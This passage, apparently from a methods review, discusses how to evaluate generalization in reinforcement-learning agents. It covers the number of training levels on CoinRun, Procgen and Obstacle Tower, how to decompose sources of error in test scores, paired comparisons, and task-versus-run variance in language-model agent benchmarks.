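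The agents' scores did not always fall. IMPALA's score on Asterix rose from 3,543 to 240,218 when Obelix replaced the hero, while DQN's fell from 10,212 to 3,812. IMPALA's average over all the variations also stayed above expert human level. Readers need both the raw scores and the percentages to see such cases.

The paper is also unclear about its seeds. Blüml and colleagues mention three evaluation seeds per agent in one place and three separately trained agents in another. They downloaded many of the agents already trained, so a reader cannot be sure how much the results depend on luck in training.

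Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *JAXtari*, for which they rewrote more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors and let researchers edit the rules directly. They trained PPO on 15 unmodified games with three seeds and tested it on modified versions without further training. Performance fell on most of the modifications, including simplifications and changes only to the artwork. They ask researchers to report the original score, the modified score and the change between them. They also warn that some modifications alter the objective or the best strategy, so a lower score on those may not mean that the agent generalizes badly.

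A modified game is a different test from a held-out level. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, separates new maps, which test robustness within the same rules, from new game modes, which test adaptation to different rules. A large drop in score on a modified Atari game is strong evidence that the agent relied on whatever the researchers changed, but it does not estimate the average return over a family of levels, because the researchers picked the changes by hand.

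### Choosing agents and algorithms by training score

Even on the training game, one number can describe an agent poorly. Clary and colleagues found that their frozen Q\*bert agents rarely scored near their own average. In Breakout, their PPO agents' scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level, yet the usual summary, a mean of 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2, makes them look consistent. The standard error shows only how precisely the researchers know the average. If it was calculated from all 1,000 games (ten agents, 100 games each), the scores had a standard deviation of about 100.

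When a researcher picks the best of several agents, choosing the one with the highest single score favours erratic agents over good ones, and even the highest average is partly due to luck. Clary and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of scores and testing the chosen agent again on new episodes. Both take little compute because neither requires more training.

Training scores can also favour the wrong algorithm. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots in an unchanging simulator, then added noise to the sensors, motors or surroundings, or changed physical properties such as mass and friction. They trained 12 agents for each setting and averaged 20 test episodes per condition. Across seven variants of PPO, they compared training return with a test score that summed performance over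 increasing amounts of disturbance. Variants with higher training returns tended to have lower test scores. The correlation was negative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and disturbance, and it reached −0.946 for HalfCheetah, a running robot, with noisy sensors.

The evidence for any single combination is weaker than this suggests. With only seven variants, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.75 to pass the usual 5% significance test, and only three of the 20 do. The 20 results also come from the same trained variants, so they are not independent. Zhao and colleagues make a good case that training return is an unreliable guide to transfer, but a weaker case that higher training return generally goes with worse transfer.

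*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder example on Procgen. It modifies PPO's critic, a network that predicts returns during training and is not used afterwards. A researcher with only the training scores would have chosen its FiLM variant over its PopArt variant, which did better on held-out levels. On the training levels, FiLM improved on ordinary PPO by 16.5% and PopArt by 10.0%. On held-out levels, FiLM improved on it by 21.2% and PopArt by 33.3%. FiLM scored higher than PopArt in 10 of the 16 games on the training levels, and PopArt scored higher in 11 of the 16 on the held-out levels.

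### When a fixed-environment result is the right one

Some questions are about learning itself, and new levels would only complicate them. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether sharing a critic between environments distorts learning. They trained and tested on the same two levels of CartPole, a simple game of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with normal gravity in one level and five times that in the other. They explain that they were studying the learning signal, not generalization to unseen levels. Delfosse and colleagues also had a question about learning, whether their versions of Atari games were about as hard to learn as the originals, so they compared training curves on the two.

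Machado and colleagues recommend measuring Atari agents while they learn. They report the average score over the last 100 training episodes before 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. This shows whether an algorithm keeps what it has learned, whereas the best checkpoint's score doesn't show whether performance later collapsed.

A fixed-environment result is also appropriate when the agent will work in the setting where it trained. Zhao and colleagues accept that this can be true for games like Atari, but say it is generally impossible for a robot that trains in a simulator and works in the real world. Zhang and colleagues note that memorising is not always a fault, since people rely on muscle memory for practised movements. It can make adapting to a change slow, though, and in their example an experienced rider can take months to relearn a bicycle with reversed steering. If the setting varies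 slightly between attempts, the test should include that variation, and sticky actions are a reasonable substitute for it.

### How to label the result

Liu and colleagues label their Procgen training results well. They caption the scores "evaluation return on the 200 pinned training levels", where "pinned" means that the same 200 levels were used throughout training. A separate table covers 600 unseen levels. If the first caption had been only "evaluation return", readers could easily have mistaken the scores for held-out results, because both tests used frozen weights and freshly reset levels.

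They also distinguish this score from the ordinary training curve, which averages the last 100 finished episodes. Short episodes finish more often, so they count for more in that curve. In the pinned-level test, the agent plays each level exactly once and always takes the most probable action. However, the caption of the training-level table, which describes how they normalized the scores, mistakenly calls the numbers test returns.

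A full label for the Procgen result would read: "fixed-environment result: mean return on the 200 training levels, one episode per level, most probable action, average of the last four evaluations, 10 agent seeds". For a single Atari game, the label should include the game version, the sticky-action probability and the type of random start. "Performance on Procgen" and "performance on Atari" are too vague.

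## How many training levels does a generalization result need?

An agent trained on one level usually fails on others, while an agent that gets a new level in every episode cannot rely on memorising levels. Most generalization experiments fall between these extremes. Researchers train an agent on a fixed set of levels and test it on held-out ones. The number of training levels strongly affects the result, and the number needed for good transfer differs between games by a factor of ten or more.

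### The CoinRun experiment

Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on eight sets of CoinRun levels, ranging from 100 levels to 16,000. Each episode used a random level from the agent's set. A ninth agent trained on an unbounded set, with a new level generated for every episode. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, and each test score is an average over 10,000 episodes. Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment five times with new training sets each time, so no result depends on a single choice of levels.

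They ran the experiment with two neural networks. The shallow one, from early DQN agents, has three convolutional layers, which scan the picture for local patterns. The deep one, from the IMPALA agent, has 15 layers. The table gives the percentage of levels finished, averaged over the five repetitions.

| Training levels | Shallow, training levels | Shallow, held-out levels | Deep, training levels | Deep, held-out levels |
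|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

As the number of training levels grew, the deep network's training score stayed between 97.7% and 99.4%, while its held-out score rose from 66.6% to 98.3%. Its generalization gap was 33 points with 100 levels, 1.8 points with 4,000 and 0.3 points with 16,000. The larger sets gave better transfer even though the agents practised each level far less. The training budget allows 2.56 million steps per level with 100 levels, but only 16,000 steps per level with 16,000 levels.

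The unbounded row also shows roughly how noisy the results are. Almost every level in that condition was new to the agent in training as well as in testing, so the true gap should be about zero. The measured gaps were 0.8 points for the shallow network and −0.2 for the deep one, so differences of a point or less in the table mean little.

### A small training set can hide a difference between methods

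With 100 training levels, the two networks scored almost the same on held-out levels, 66.8% and 66.6%. The deep network led by about 10 points with 500 levels, more than 17 with 4,000, and about 8 with the unbounded set. A researcher who compared them only at 100 levels would have concluded that the choice of network doesn't affect generalization.

The two networks probably tied because both could memorise 100 levels almost perfectly, and so few levels contain too little variety for the better network to learn anything more general. Cobbe and colleagues did not test this explanation.

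Their later comparisons have the same limitation. They used only one training set size, 500 levels, to test several methods for reducing overfitting, such as penalising large weights and masking parts of the picture. These methods helped at that size, but the experiments cannot show whether they would still help with 5,000 levels, where there is less overfitting to reduce.

### Other games need other numbers

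Cobbe and colleagues ran the experiment on two more games with the deep network, adding memory because the agents must explore. In CoinRun-Platforms, several coins are scattered over a larger level. Each coin is worth 1, and collecting all of them earns another 9. These are the agents' average returns after 2 billion training steps, with three repetitions.

| Training levels | Training return | Held-out return |
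|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Unbounded | 16.0 | 15.9 |

The generalization gap had almost disappeared at 6,400 levels, but the held-out return rose by another 40% as the training set grew further. A closed gap therefore does not show that an agent has trained on enough levels. These agents also had not finished learning. With unrestricted levels, training converged only after about 6 billion steps, at a return of about 20.

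The other game, RandomMazes, asks the agent to find the exit of a maze between 3 and 25 cells wide while seeing only the nine-by-nine patch around it. With 16,000 training mazes, agents solved 99.2% of those mazes and 87.5% of new ones, a gap of almost 12 points. In CoinRun, the gap with 16,000 levels was 0.3 points. In RandomMazes, it was still 5 to 6 points at 32,000 levels and 0.9 at 64,000, and it closed at 128,000. RandomMazes looks much simpler than CoinRun, so simple graphics don't mean that a small training set is enough. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the type of memory they used generalizes poorly.

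The Procgen study extended the experiment to 16 games. Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with four agent seeds per size. Agents strongly overfitted to the small sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalization gap.

### Why training scores can rise with more levels

An image classifier's score on its training data usually falls as the data grow, because there is more to memorise. But the CoinRun-Platforms agents' training return fell from 14.0 to 10.4 as the number of training levels rose to 1,600, then climbed to 16.0 with more levels. The Procgen study found a similar climb in many of its games.

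Cobbe and colleagues attribute the higher training scores on larger level sets to an "implicit curriculum". Levels from one generator vary widely in difficulty, so an agent can learn a skill on easy levels and use it on harder ones. With a large enough training set, the agent learns skills that transfer between levels, and these skills also raise its training score.

Variety also helps an agent find rewards. An agent learns nothing from a level until it happens to reach some reward there, and in a large set, some levels are easy enough for an untrained agent to finish by luck. For each of eight Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues picked one hard level on which random play almost never earns anything. PPO trained on that level alone had a mean return of zero after 200 million steps.

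Experiments with a deliberate curriculum partly support this explanation. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen and colleagues raised the difficulty of new levels slightly after each win and lowered it after each loss. In a game based on *Frogger*, agents trained this way won 57% of the hardest generated levels, while agents trained only at full difficulty won none. In a game based on *Boulder Dash*, agents trained with the curriculum never got beyond easy levels in training and scored 4.9 on the hardest levels, against 8.3 for agents trained at full difficulty. Easy levels can evidently help, but Cobbe and colleagues did not compare sets of equal size with and without them, so the curriculum remains a plausible explanation of their curves.

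### Where 200 and 500 come from

Training agents on many training-set sizes takes a lot of compute. One run of 200 million steps took about 24 hours on a GPU, so training four agents on each of 16 games took about 1,500 GPU-hours for a single set size. Cobbe and colleagues call regular use of the full experiment impractical. They recommend 500 training levels for the hard version of Procgen, a size they chose "to be near the region where generalization begins to take effect".

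This number of training levels is a sensible choice for comparing methods, because agents trained on that many levels transfer some skill to new levels and still have plenty of room to improve. It was never meant to be enough for good transfer. In CoinRun, training on 500 levels left a generalization gap of 19 points for the deep network and 27 for the shallow one.

The choice of 200 levels for the easy version is less well supported. Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on them for 25 million steps, which cuts a run to about three processor-hours, but they did not vary the number of levels on the easy version or explain why they chose 200. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* reports that the standard PPO agent has a mean score of only 0.33 on held-out levels under this protocol. A score of 0 matches an agent trained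 without seeing the screen, and 1 is roughly the best achievable score. A new method can therefore beat PPO by a wide margin after training on 200 levels and still play new levels badly.

### Are Obstacle Tower's 100 towers enough?

Juliani and colleagues give no reason for training on 100 towers, and the only other training set they tried had one tower. Their 100 towers are not directly comparable with 100 CoinRun levels because a tower in version 1.0 has up to 25 floors, for a total of up to 2,500. But the agents saw only some of these floors. Rainbow solved fewer than five floors on average in the no-generalization test, so it probably trained mostly on the lowest five or six floors of each tower, about 500 or 600 floors with the simplest layouts.

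Pleines and colleagues trained a stronger agent on 100 towers, in three separate runs. It reached floor 8.66 on average in the training towers but only about floor 6 in new towers with familiar themes, a drop of about 30%. The size of the drop is uncertain because the second figure comes from just five towers. Rainbow improved from 1.0 floors to 3.4 when it trained on 100 towers instead of one. Together, these results suggest that training on 100 towers produces some transfer but doesn't close the gap between training towers and new ones. A score from the weak test therefore describes how well an agent generalizes from 100 towers, and an agent trained on 1,000 might do much better.

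### Training on every level the generator can make

Researchers can avoid choosing how many levels to use by training on the unbounded set of levels. Procgen's protocol does this to measure sample efficiency, which is how well an agent performs after a given number of steps. Every training episode then uses a new level, so the training curve measures performance on unseen levels.

In the CoinRun study, Cobbe and colleagues accept learning curves on an unbounded set of levels as a reasonable proxy for generalization. The deep network learned faster than the shallow one on that set and also transferred better from 500 levels. But they warn that well-chosen training settings can speed up learning without improving generalization, and they consider a fixed training set the more useful test. Training on an unbounded set also cannot show how an agent would cope with limited experience, which matters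 to anyone with only a few hundred training levels.

Unlimited levels do not guarantee continued learning either. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) trained agents on an endless supply of tasks from Kinetix, a generator of simulated physics problems. Agents stopped improving early when they gathered experience from too few parallel copies of the environment. About 65,000 copies seemed to be enough for the smallest tasks, while larger tasks benefited more from further increases. When levels are unlimited, the numbers of steps and parallel copies matter as much as the number of levels does in a fixed set.

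### What papers of 2025 and 2026 use

Most recent Procgen work keeps the easy-mode convention of 200 training levels. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains on seeds 0 to 199. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps and tests on all other levels.

Experiments with the same number of training levels can also be quite different. Liu and colleagues trained on 200 levels per game, 100 easy and 100 hard. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains a world model, a network that learns to imitate the game, on a million recorded steps from 200 levels, and then trains the agent inside that model. The recordings average about 5,000 steps per level, compared with 125,000 in the standard easy protocol.

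The convention for hard levels has drifted further. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 1,000 levels and 100 million steps, although the Procgen study it cites recommends 500 levels and used 200 million steps. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) went back to 500 levels but kept the 100 million steps. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 500 levels, cuts training to 50 million steps to save time, and covers eight of the 16 games.

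A much smaller set of training levels can be right for a special purpose. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trains CoinRun agents on 20 levels for 150,000 steps, and agents for a simple grid world on one level each. Its goal is to predict from an agent's weights how well the agent will generalize, which requires agents with a wide range of scores, including complete failures. Its scores would therefore be a poor baseline for other studies.

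Dividing the steps by the levels shows how different these settings are.

| Experiment | Training levels | Steps | Steps per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen easy, as recommended | 200 | 25 million | 125,000 |
| Procgen hard, as in the 2019 study | 500 | 200 million | 400,000 |
| *Impoola*, hard | 1,000 | 100 million | 100,000 |
| *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, hard | 500 | 100 million | 200,000 |
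| *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework*, hard | 500 | 50 million | 100,000 |
| *Leveraging weights signals*, CoinRun | 20 | 150,000 | 7,500 |

Two papers that both report "Procgen, hard" can differ by a factor of two in training levels and a factor of four in steps, so a reader cannot tell how much of a difference between their scores comes from the methods.

### More steps or more levels?

Extra steps on a small training set may improve only the training score. Keshari first trained agents on 200 easy levels for 8 million steps, a third of the recommended budget, and then extended training on three games to 25 million steps. In Heist, where the agent collects keys to reach a gem, the longer runs reached a return of 6.94 on the training levels, compared with 3.54 for random play, but the held-out return did not change. The longer runs also used 256 copies of the game instead of 16, so they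 differed in more than the number of steps. Still, the result suggests 200 levels of Heist were too few for PPO to learn a skill that transfers.

Adding training levels without adding training steps can also improve generalization less than expected. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained PPO agents to play *Super Mario Bros.* on 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 50,000 generated levels, then tested them on 1,000 held-out levels. All agents earned reward for progress and for winning. The "killer" agents also earned reward for defeating enemies, and the "collector" agents for picking up items. The table gives the percentage of held-out levels won.

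| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

The runner stopped improving after 10,000 levels, the collector kept improving, and the killer got worse. The number of levels needed therefore depended on the reward, even within the same game. Arimura and colleagues suggest that the killer needed more practice per level, since every agent trained for the same number of steps and a larger set left fewer steps for each level. They did not test this by training the killer for longer, and they do not state the total number of steps, so readers cannot work out how much practice each level received.

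Their win rates also overstate how reliably the agents win, because a level counts as won if any of ten attempts succeeds. An agent with a one-in-ten chance on every level would score about 65%, which is roughly the runner's best result. The comparison between set sizes is more informative than the percentages.

### What to report

A paper should give the number of training levels, the difficulty setting and the seeds. "The standard protocol" is too vague, since researchers have used that phrase for different numbers of levels. The paper should also give the total number of training steps next to the number of levels, because training on the same levels for a different number of steps can produce a different agent.

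A paper should also say whether all agents shared one training set or each drew its own. OpenAI's published training code makes sharing easy, because its command for 500 levels always selects the same ones unless the user changes the starting seed. Sharing gives every method the same levels, but the result may then depend on quirks of those levels, and training more agents on them will not average the quirks out. The same problem affects the wider literature when many papers train on seeds 0 to 199. A better design uses several training sets and trains each method on each of them. The spread between runs then includes variation from the choice of levels, and the comparison between methods stays fair.

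If the compute budget allows, testing several training-set sizes is more informative than testing one. On the easy version of Procgen, training five agents per game at each of three sizes on all 16 games would take about 720 processor-hours at the 2019 speed, less than half the processor time needed for four agents per game at one size on the hard version. Sizes of 200, 2,000 and unbounded levels would show whether a method's advantage grows, shrinks or disappears with more levels. A paper that tests only one size should limit its claim to that size, for example "generalizes better than PPO from 200 easy levels after 25 million steps".

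## How many test levels are enough?

The number of test levels affects how precisely researchers can measure what an agent learned in training. Five test levels may all happen to be easy, which would make the average score too high even if the researchers ran the test carefully. The weak test in Obstacle Tower uses five new towers, while each CoinRun score averages 10,000 episodes per agent. Whether five is too few or 10,000 is more than necessary depends on how much scores vary between agents, levels and attempts.

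### Four sources of error

Suppose a researcher trains $A$ agents with one algorithm, draws $L$ test levels at random from the generator, and has every agent play every level $E$ times. The reported score is the mean of all $A \times L \times E$ returns. It estimates $\mu$, the algorithm's average return over all the agents it could produce and all the levels the generator could build.

The return of agent $a$ on level $l$ in episode $e$ is $\mu$ plus four deviations:

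$$Y_{ale} = \mu + \alpha_a + \lambda_l + \gamma_{al} + \varepsilon_{ale}.$$

The term $\alpha_a$ is how much better or worse the agent is than a typical agent from the same algorithm, and $\lambda_l$ is how much easier or harder the level is than a typical level. The term $\gamma_{al}$ is the agent's particular strength or weakness on that level, and $\varepsilon_{ale}$ is chance variation within the episode. These four terms have standard deviations $s_A$, $s_L$, $s_{AL}$ and $s_E$.

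The mean of $n$ independent draws has a variance (the square of its standard deviation) of $s^2/n$. However many episodes the researcher plays, the reported mean contains only $A$ different values of $\alpha$ and $L$ different values of $\lambda$. It contains $AL$ values of $\gamma$ and $ALE$ values of $\varepsilon$. If the deviations are independent of one another, their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{s_A^2}{A} + \frac{s_L^2}{L} + \frac{s_{AL}^2}{AL} + \frac{s_E^2}{ALE}.$$

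- $s_A^2/A$ is the error from luck in training. Only more trained agents reduce it.
- $s_L^2/L$ is the error from drawing levels that are easier or harder than usual. Only more levels reduce it.
- $s_{AL}^2/(AL)$ is the error from particular agents suiting particular levels. More agents or more levels reduce it.
- $s_E^2/(ALE)$ is the error from chance during play. More of anything reduces it, including repeated attempts.

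The square root of the total is the standard error of the reported mean.

Psychologists met the same problem much earlier, because in many of their experiments a sample of people responds to a sample of words or pictures. An analysis that allows for differences between people but not between pictures makes the result look more certain than it is. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, on brain-imaging experiments, recommends a model that treats both people and pictures as random samples. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, advise at least 1,600 observations per condition in reaction-time experiments, for example 40 people and 40 words. That figure is meant for small differences in reaction time and does not apply to games, but the principle of sampling many people as well as many words does.

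### A worked example

Take a tower-climbing game like Obstacle Tower, with invented standard deviations of 1 floor between agents, 2 floors between towers, 1 floor for the pairing of agent and tower, and 1.5 floors between episodes. Five agents each climb the same five towers once. The variance of the mean is

$$\frac{1^2}{5} + \frac{2^2}{5} + \frac{1^2}{25} + \frac{1.5^2}{25} = 0.20 + 0.80 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 1.13,$$

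so the standard error is about 1.06 floors. The towers account for about 70% of the variance.

Treating the 25 scores as independent gives a much smaller standard error. The four variances sum to 8.25, and dividing by 25 gives 0.33, whose square root is 0.57. But the scores are not independent, because an unusually easy tower raises five of them at once. The 25 climbs therefore provide far less information about towers than climbs of 25 different towers would.

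The table applies the formula to other designs.

| Agents | Towers | Episodes per pairing | Total episodes | Standard error (floors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 25 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 250 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 50 | 1 | 250 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 100 | 1 | 500 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 100 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.30 |

Running ten episodes per pairing lowers the error only from 1.06 to 1.02, because there are still just five towers. Spreading the same 250 episodes over 50 towers lowers it to 0.54. When the numbers of agents and episodes are fixed, one attempt at each of many levels estimates $\mu$ at least as well as repeated attempts at a few. Repeats are still useful when levels are scarce, or to measure how consistently an agent plays.

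Going from 100 to 1,000 towers lowers the error only from 0.50 to 0.45, which is as low as five agents can go in this example. A rough guide is to add levels until $s_L^2/L$ is small next to $s_A^2/A$. Here the two terms are equal at 20 towers, and at 100 towers the level term is a fifth of the agent term. Testing also takes few steps compared with training. If a climb lasts 2,000 steps, 100 test climbs take 200,000 steps, or 1% of the 20 million steps that Juliani and colleagues used to train one agent.

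The usual 95% interval, two standard errors on either side of the mean, is too narrow for the smallest design because five agents and five towers give only rough estimates of the standard deviations. With a more accurate multiplier of about 2.5, the interval extends 2.7 floors on either side, so an average of 3.4 floors would be compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.7 to 6.1.

Giving each agent its own five towers, 25 in all, would cut the standard error from 1.06 to 0.70 without any extra episodes. Something similar happens by default in Procgen when the test uses an unlimited stream of levels. But then two agents' scores differ partly because their levels did, which makes the agents harder to compare.

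### When an agent passes every level

In a game with only success and failure, a perfect record on a few levels looks more impressive than it is. Suppose one agent fails on a fraction $f$ of all the levels the generator can build. Its chance of passing $L$ randomly drawn levels in a row is $(1-f)^L$. The largest failure rate compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

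$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/L}.$$

If an agent passes all five of its test levels, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 45%. An agent that fails on nearly half of all levels will still pass five out of five about once in twenty tests. If it passes all 100 of 100 levels, the bound is about 3%, and lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 levels without a failure. When an agent passes every level and there are more than about 20, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of levels.

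The number of different levels matters more than the number of attempts. If an agent always does the same thing on the same level and succeeds on all 100 attempts at five levels, twenty at each, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 45%. Five agents that each pass the same 20 levels also have 100 successes between them. If agents trained with the same algorithm tend to fail on the same levels, the evidence is closer to 20 successes, with a bound of 14%, than to 100.

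If an agent tries each test level once and passes 70% of them, the 95% confidence interval for its pass rate is about ±9 percentage points with 100 levels and ±0.9 points with 10,000. A test of 100 levels can therefore distinguish a good CoinRun agent from a poor one, but not two agents whose pass rates differ by 5 points.

### When the levels are the whole target

The formula includes $s_L^2/L$ because the test levels represent all the untested levels as well. If the claim concerns only the tested levels, their difficulty is part of what is measured, and the term drops out. The same reasoning applies to agents, which can be a sample of what an algorithm produces or the only agents anyone will use. The table gives the standard error for four claims in the worked example, with five agents, five towers and one episode each.

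| The claim concerns | Terms that count | Standard error (floors) |
|---|---|---|
| these five agents on these five towers | $s_E$ | 0.30 |
| the algorithm on these five towers | $s_A$, $s_{AL}$, $s_E$ | 0.57 |
| these five agents on all towers | $s_L$, $s_{AL}$, $s_E$ | 0.96 |
| the algorithm on all towers | all four | 1.06 |

The 0.57 in this table matches the result of the mistaken calculation above only because of the numbers I chose for the example. With other standard deviations, the two values would differ.

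Some tests include every case they are meant to assess. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving-theory exam whose questions are published in advance, so a learner needs to know only those questions. A fixed-environment result on a stated list of training levels is similar. No other levels are available or needed, so extra test time is best used for repeated attempts. A claim about held-out levels is different, because towers 1001 to 1005 matter only as a sample of the levels the agent has not seen.

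*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two targets in tests of language models. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the choice of questions, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the publication, the textbook standard error (the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of their number) is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. The formula works for generalized accuracy because each question supplies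 one score for one finished model. It fails in the tower example because the 25 scores share five towers and five agents.

Authors can state in one sentence which sources of variation their intervals cover. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained language models to write code, with some of the rewards coming from a faulty grader, and repeated their main experiments with several agent seeds. They write that their intervals across seeds "concern a fixed set of 90 validation problems" and that they did not resample the problems. Readers then know that the intervals cover randomness in training but not the choice of problems.

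### Testing two algorithms on the same levels

Most papers want to know which of two algorithms is better. If both play the same test levels, an easy level raises both scores, and much of the effect cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between how hard the levels are for one algorithm and how hard they are for the other. If both algorithms have the same four standard deviations, the variance of the difference between their means is

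$$2\left[\frac{s_A^2}{A} + \frac{(1-\rho)\,s_L^2}{L} + \frac{s_{AL}^2}{AL} + \frac{s_E^2}{ALE}\right].$$

If each algorithm is tested on its own random levels, $\rho = 0$ and the standard error of the difference in the five-tower example is 1.50 floors. With shared towers, it falls to 0.99 if $\rho$ is 0.8, and to 0.81 if the towers are equally hard for both algorithms. With 100 towers, sharing them lowers the error only from 0.70 to 0.66 when $\rho$ is 0.8.

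Testing two agents on the same levels takes no extra work, only using the same list of level seeds twice. Wang gives an example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the researcher ignores the pairing, two language models that each solve about half of the problems must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4 points for typical pairs of models.

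Wang also found that when two models answer the same questions, chance in their answers usually adds more error to the comparison than the choice of questions does. Similar models tend to do poorly on the same questions, so the effect of question difficulty mostly cancels, but the chance variation remains. Repeated attempts are therefore more useful for a paired comparison than for estimating one model's score.

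Testing both algorithms on the same levels doesn't reduce the error from luck in training, because the PPO and Rainbow training runs are independent even when they have the same number. It also can't remove the part of $s_L$ that differs between the algorithms. If PPO happens to be good at towers with long corridors and three of the five test towers have them, PPO will look better on the shared towers than it would on towers in general. Only testing on more levels reduces this error. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for language-model agents in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*: a task that is hard for every model leaves their relative standing unchanged, but a task that suits one model more than another can change the ranking.

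### One comparison, three draws of test levels

Keshari directly measured how much the choice of test levels can matter. The study compared two network designs for processing the game image, the standard IMPALA network and a variant that combines image features at several scales. It tested six agents of each design on held-out levels of the Procgen game Heist after 25 million training steps.

Procgen picks the level for each test episode at random, so testing the same frozen agents again gives a different selection of levels unless the researcher fixes the seed. Keshari used three evaluation seeds and ran 128 episodes per agent with each, all on the same pool of 100 held-out levels. If all 100 levels are equally likely in every episode, 128 episodes cover only about 72 of them, and some come up several times.

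For each draw, Keshari tested whether the two designs had different held-out returns. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the designs were equally good, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. At the usual threshold of 0.05, whether the designs differed significantly depended on the draw, even though the agents' weights were the same. The average difference was small, about 0.7 on a game that gives a reward of 10 per level.

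The agents sampled their actions, so some of the variation probably comes from chance during play as well as from the levels. But all three draws used the same 100 levels, and a new set of 100 from the generator would have added variation not captured in this experiment. The difference between the designs' generalization gaps was more consistent, with a p-value of 0.019 or less on every draw.

Keshari's remedy is to fix the seed of every draw and average each agent's results over all three draws before testing. One agent's three results come from the same weights, so they must not count as three independent agents. Fixing the seed alone would make the result repeatable but no more accurate, because an unlucky draw would repeat exactly.

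### Tasks and repeated runs for language-model agents

Language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, are now tested much more than game-playing agents. Their tasks correspond to levels, and repeated runs of a task correspond to episodes. Most studies test one finished model, so there is usually no counterpart to $A$. Several 2026 studies separate the error due to the choice of tasks from the error due to variation between repeated runs.

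In *PhysDesignBench*, Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 26 engineering problems, such as designing an optical filter, and ran one agent three times on all of them. Its mean score was 0.316 on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimated the uncertainty in this mean by resampling, which means drawing from the results at random, with repeats allowed, thousands of times and recording how much the mean changes. Resampling only the runs gave an interval of 0.305 to 0.326. Resampling the problems as well gave 0.230 to 0.400, about eight times as wide.

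The wider interval is due to average scores varying more between tasks (standard deviation 0.225) than between runs of the same task (0.039). Dividing 0.225 by the square root of the number of tasks, 26, gives a standard error of 0.044, which accounts for nearly all of that interval's width. A hundred more runs of the same tasks would barely narrow it. *DeltaScience* (2026), a set of 65 scientific problems with five runs each, also reports the two kinds of variation separately.

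The textbook standard error, which treats every run as independent, can be too large for a fixed set of tasks and too small for new ones. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) shows this in a coding-agent experiment. The baseline agent attempted each of 128 tasks four times and succeeded in about a fifth of the 512 runs. Across two such sessions, it always solved 10 of the tasks, never solved 83, and had mixed results on the other 35. The textbook formula gives a standard error of 1.75 percentage points. For the same 128 tasks, the real figure is 1.01 points, because most tasks come out the same way every time. For 128 new tasks of the same kind, the same data imply about 3.0 points, because the runs cover only 128 different tasks.

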